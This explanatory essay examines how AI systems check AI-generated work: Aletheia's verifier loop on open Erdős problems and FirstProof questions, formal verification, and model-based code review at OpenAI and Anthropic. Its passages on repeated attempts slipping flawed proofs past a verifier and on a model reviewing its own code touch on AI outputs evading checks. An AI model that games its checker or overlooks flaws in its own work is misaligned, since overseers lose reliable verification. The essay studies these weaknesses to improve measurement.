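*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The generator writes a candidate solution and the verifier gives one of three verdicts. If the solution is correct, Aletheia outputs it. If it needs minor fixes, the reviser edits it and sends it back to the verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. Aletheia can also stop without returning a solution.

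According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, all three of Aletheia's roles run on Gemini 3 Deep Think, so the separation comes from the instructions and the order of the steps, not from different weights. A separate verdict determines whether the system publishes, repairs or discards a proof. It also saves human experts' time, which is scarce. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. They could not read 700 attempted proofs, so they read only those the verifier had passed.

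| Result | Number | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers the verifier passed | 212 | |
| Answers people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the graded answers that passed were wrong. Another 50 answered unintended questions. Some of the problem statements were faulty, and Aletheia did not have the definitions that the database uses. A verifier that receives the same incomplete problem as the generator is unlikely to notice that the generator has misread it.

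Nine of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature, and the other four seem to be new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the figure combines new proofs with rediscoveries and relies on the database's "open" labels.

The 68.5% also differs from the verifier's false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it passed. That rate can't be calculated because Feng and colleagues report no grades for the other 488 problems. If Aletheia had no right answer to any of those, it passed a wrong answer on 137 of 625 problems, or about 22%. Because right answers to open problems are so rare, most of the answers a verifier passes can be wrong even if it stops most wrong answers.

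The loop makes this worse by giving a wrong answer several chances to pass. Suppose a verifier passes only 5% of wrong proofs, and the generator makes ten attempts at a problem it can't solve. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one wrong proof passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Later versions of Aletheia did better. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, February 2026) reports results for two versions on ten questions from mathematicians' own research. Gemini 3 Deep Think then also checked the outputs, acting as a journal referee. Both versions returned nothing for four of the questions. Of the 12 answers to the other six, a majority of the experts accepted nine, and three (25%) fell short.

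The headline result of six questions solved out of ten counts only the better of the two answers to each question, and people used their own expertise to choose the better answer. The experts disagreed about one of the six solutions, which five out of seven accepted.

The extra referee rejected one answer and marked two others as fixable. One of those two, a proof for question 7, still had a critical flaw after revision. It relied on a rule about symmetric shapes that holds only under certain finiteness conditions, which the proof never established. Question 7 also needed far more computation than the others, partly because Aletheia went through more exchanges before the verifier accepted its proof. That is what one would expect if repeated attempts eventually get a flawed proof past a checker, though one proof is weak evidence.

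The fall from 68.5% to 25% can't be attributed to the verifier, because the base models, the surrounding software and the questions all changed. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) similarly notes that the FirstProof results from Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ in human involvement, disclosure and evaluation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one component.

Luong and Mirrokni come closer to comparing performance with and without separate roles. On Google DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises, Deep Think alone peaked at about 38%, while Aletheia scored about 46% with less computation. But Aletheia also searches the web, so some of the gain may come from that.

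Formal verification removes much of the doubt about whether a proof is correct. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems and counted a solution only if it passed a formal check. The best system solved about 3% of them, at $300 per attempt. This is a true success rate because the researchers chose the problems in advance. Formal checks are not always available, because mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into languages such as Lean. They also don't establish whether a formal statement captures what Erdős meant. The backlog of unchecked work is already large. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released together were unverified at the time.

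### Code review in daily use

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. OpenAI and Anthropic each report that models now review almost all of the company's pull requests. Both companies sell the tools used for these reviews.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer, which is the same underlying model as Codex, the company's code-writing system, with additional training for review. The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. When the researchers gave GPT-5 this access instead of only the changed lines, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. This shows that a reviewer benefits from evidence, but not that it has to be separate from the writer.

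OpenAI deliberately lets the reviewer miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Its developers want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct saves an average of 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it. During training, catching bugs matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a false alarm then wastes no programmer's time. OpenAI therefore uses separate checkers for training and for daily review.

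Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues infer from this that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request differ. The model could be worse at reviewing its own work, or people who submit Codex's code may respond differently to comments.

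Another test used bugs that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found fewer of these bugs when it had less computation, and the drop was steeper for Codex's code than for human code. Trębacz and colleagues note that the test covers only known problems. This is a serious gap when a model reviews its own work, because the test would never include a bug that successive OpenAI models all overlook.

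Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more elaborate division of labour. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. The system then checks their findings to remove false alarms and ranks the remaining bugs by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The agents can't approve a pull request, so a person makes the final decision. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem themselves.

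After Anthropic introduced the tool, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. This measures how much reviewing happens, not how many bugs it prevents. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, where almost half of the comments led to no change, because a comment can lead to no change without being incorrect.

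Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, 80 of them right and 20 false alarms. Programmers act on 52 of the right ones, mark one false alarm as incorrect, and ignore the other 47 comments. The reviewer's error rate is then 1% if its developer counts only the comments marked as incorrect, and 48% if it counts every comment that led to no change. The true rate is 20%. Neither company's figure measures false alarms, although OpenAI separately had people grade its reviewer's comments on open-source code.

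### Bugs that nobody finds

If the writer, the reviewer and the users all miss a bug, it never appears in these records, and the review that passed it looks like a success. Undetected errors distorted the estimates in Rajput and colleagues' cascade experiment in the same way.

A developer could estimate the number of missed bugs by comparing two reviewers. Suppose one finds 40 bugs and the other finds 30, with 20 found by both. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs, so if the two work independently, it probably found about half of all the bugs, which puts the total at about 60. Together they found 50, so about 10 remain. But if the reviewers tend to miss the same bugs, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low, so two copies of one model would be a poor choice for this test. Planting known bugs avoids this problem if they resemble the ones models write.

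Even an accurate count of the bugs a model reviewer catches wouldn't show how much it adds, because people may check less carefully when they have help. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk. Suppose people working alone catch 50% of bugs. If a model reviewer catches 40% and people who trust it catch only 10% of the rest, together they catch 46%, which is less than people caught alone. The company's records would still show many useful comments from the model.

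OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later. This is the right kind of outcome to measure, but OpenAI gives no figures and no comparison group. A company that reviews thousands of changes could easily create a comparison group. It could skip the model reviewer for a random sample of low-risk changes, have the writing model use the same amount of computation to check its own work in another random sample, and count the bugs that appear in each group over the following months.
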